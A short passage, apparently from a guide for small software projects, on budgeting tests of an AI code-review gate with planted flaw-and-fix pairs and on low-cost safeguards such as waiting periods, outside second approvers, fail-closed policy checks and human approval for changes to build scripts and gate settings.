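The small project's AI reviews are cheap, but a full test costs more than a month of reviews. The project could run 20 pairs of flaws and fixes for about $95 after each model change, and use the full set only for major changes to the gate. Its maintainers could also read all 40 changes themselves, which would take about 20 hours a month.

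A project with only one maintainer can't require two approvals. It could instead impose a waiting period on sensitive changes, or have a maintainer of another project act as the second approver. If money or time is short, the first things to set up are a policy program that fails closed, analysis rules based on the project's own past flaws, and human approval for changes to build scripts and the gate's settings. These take some initial effort but cost very little to run.
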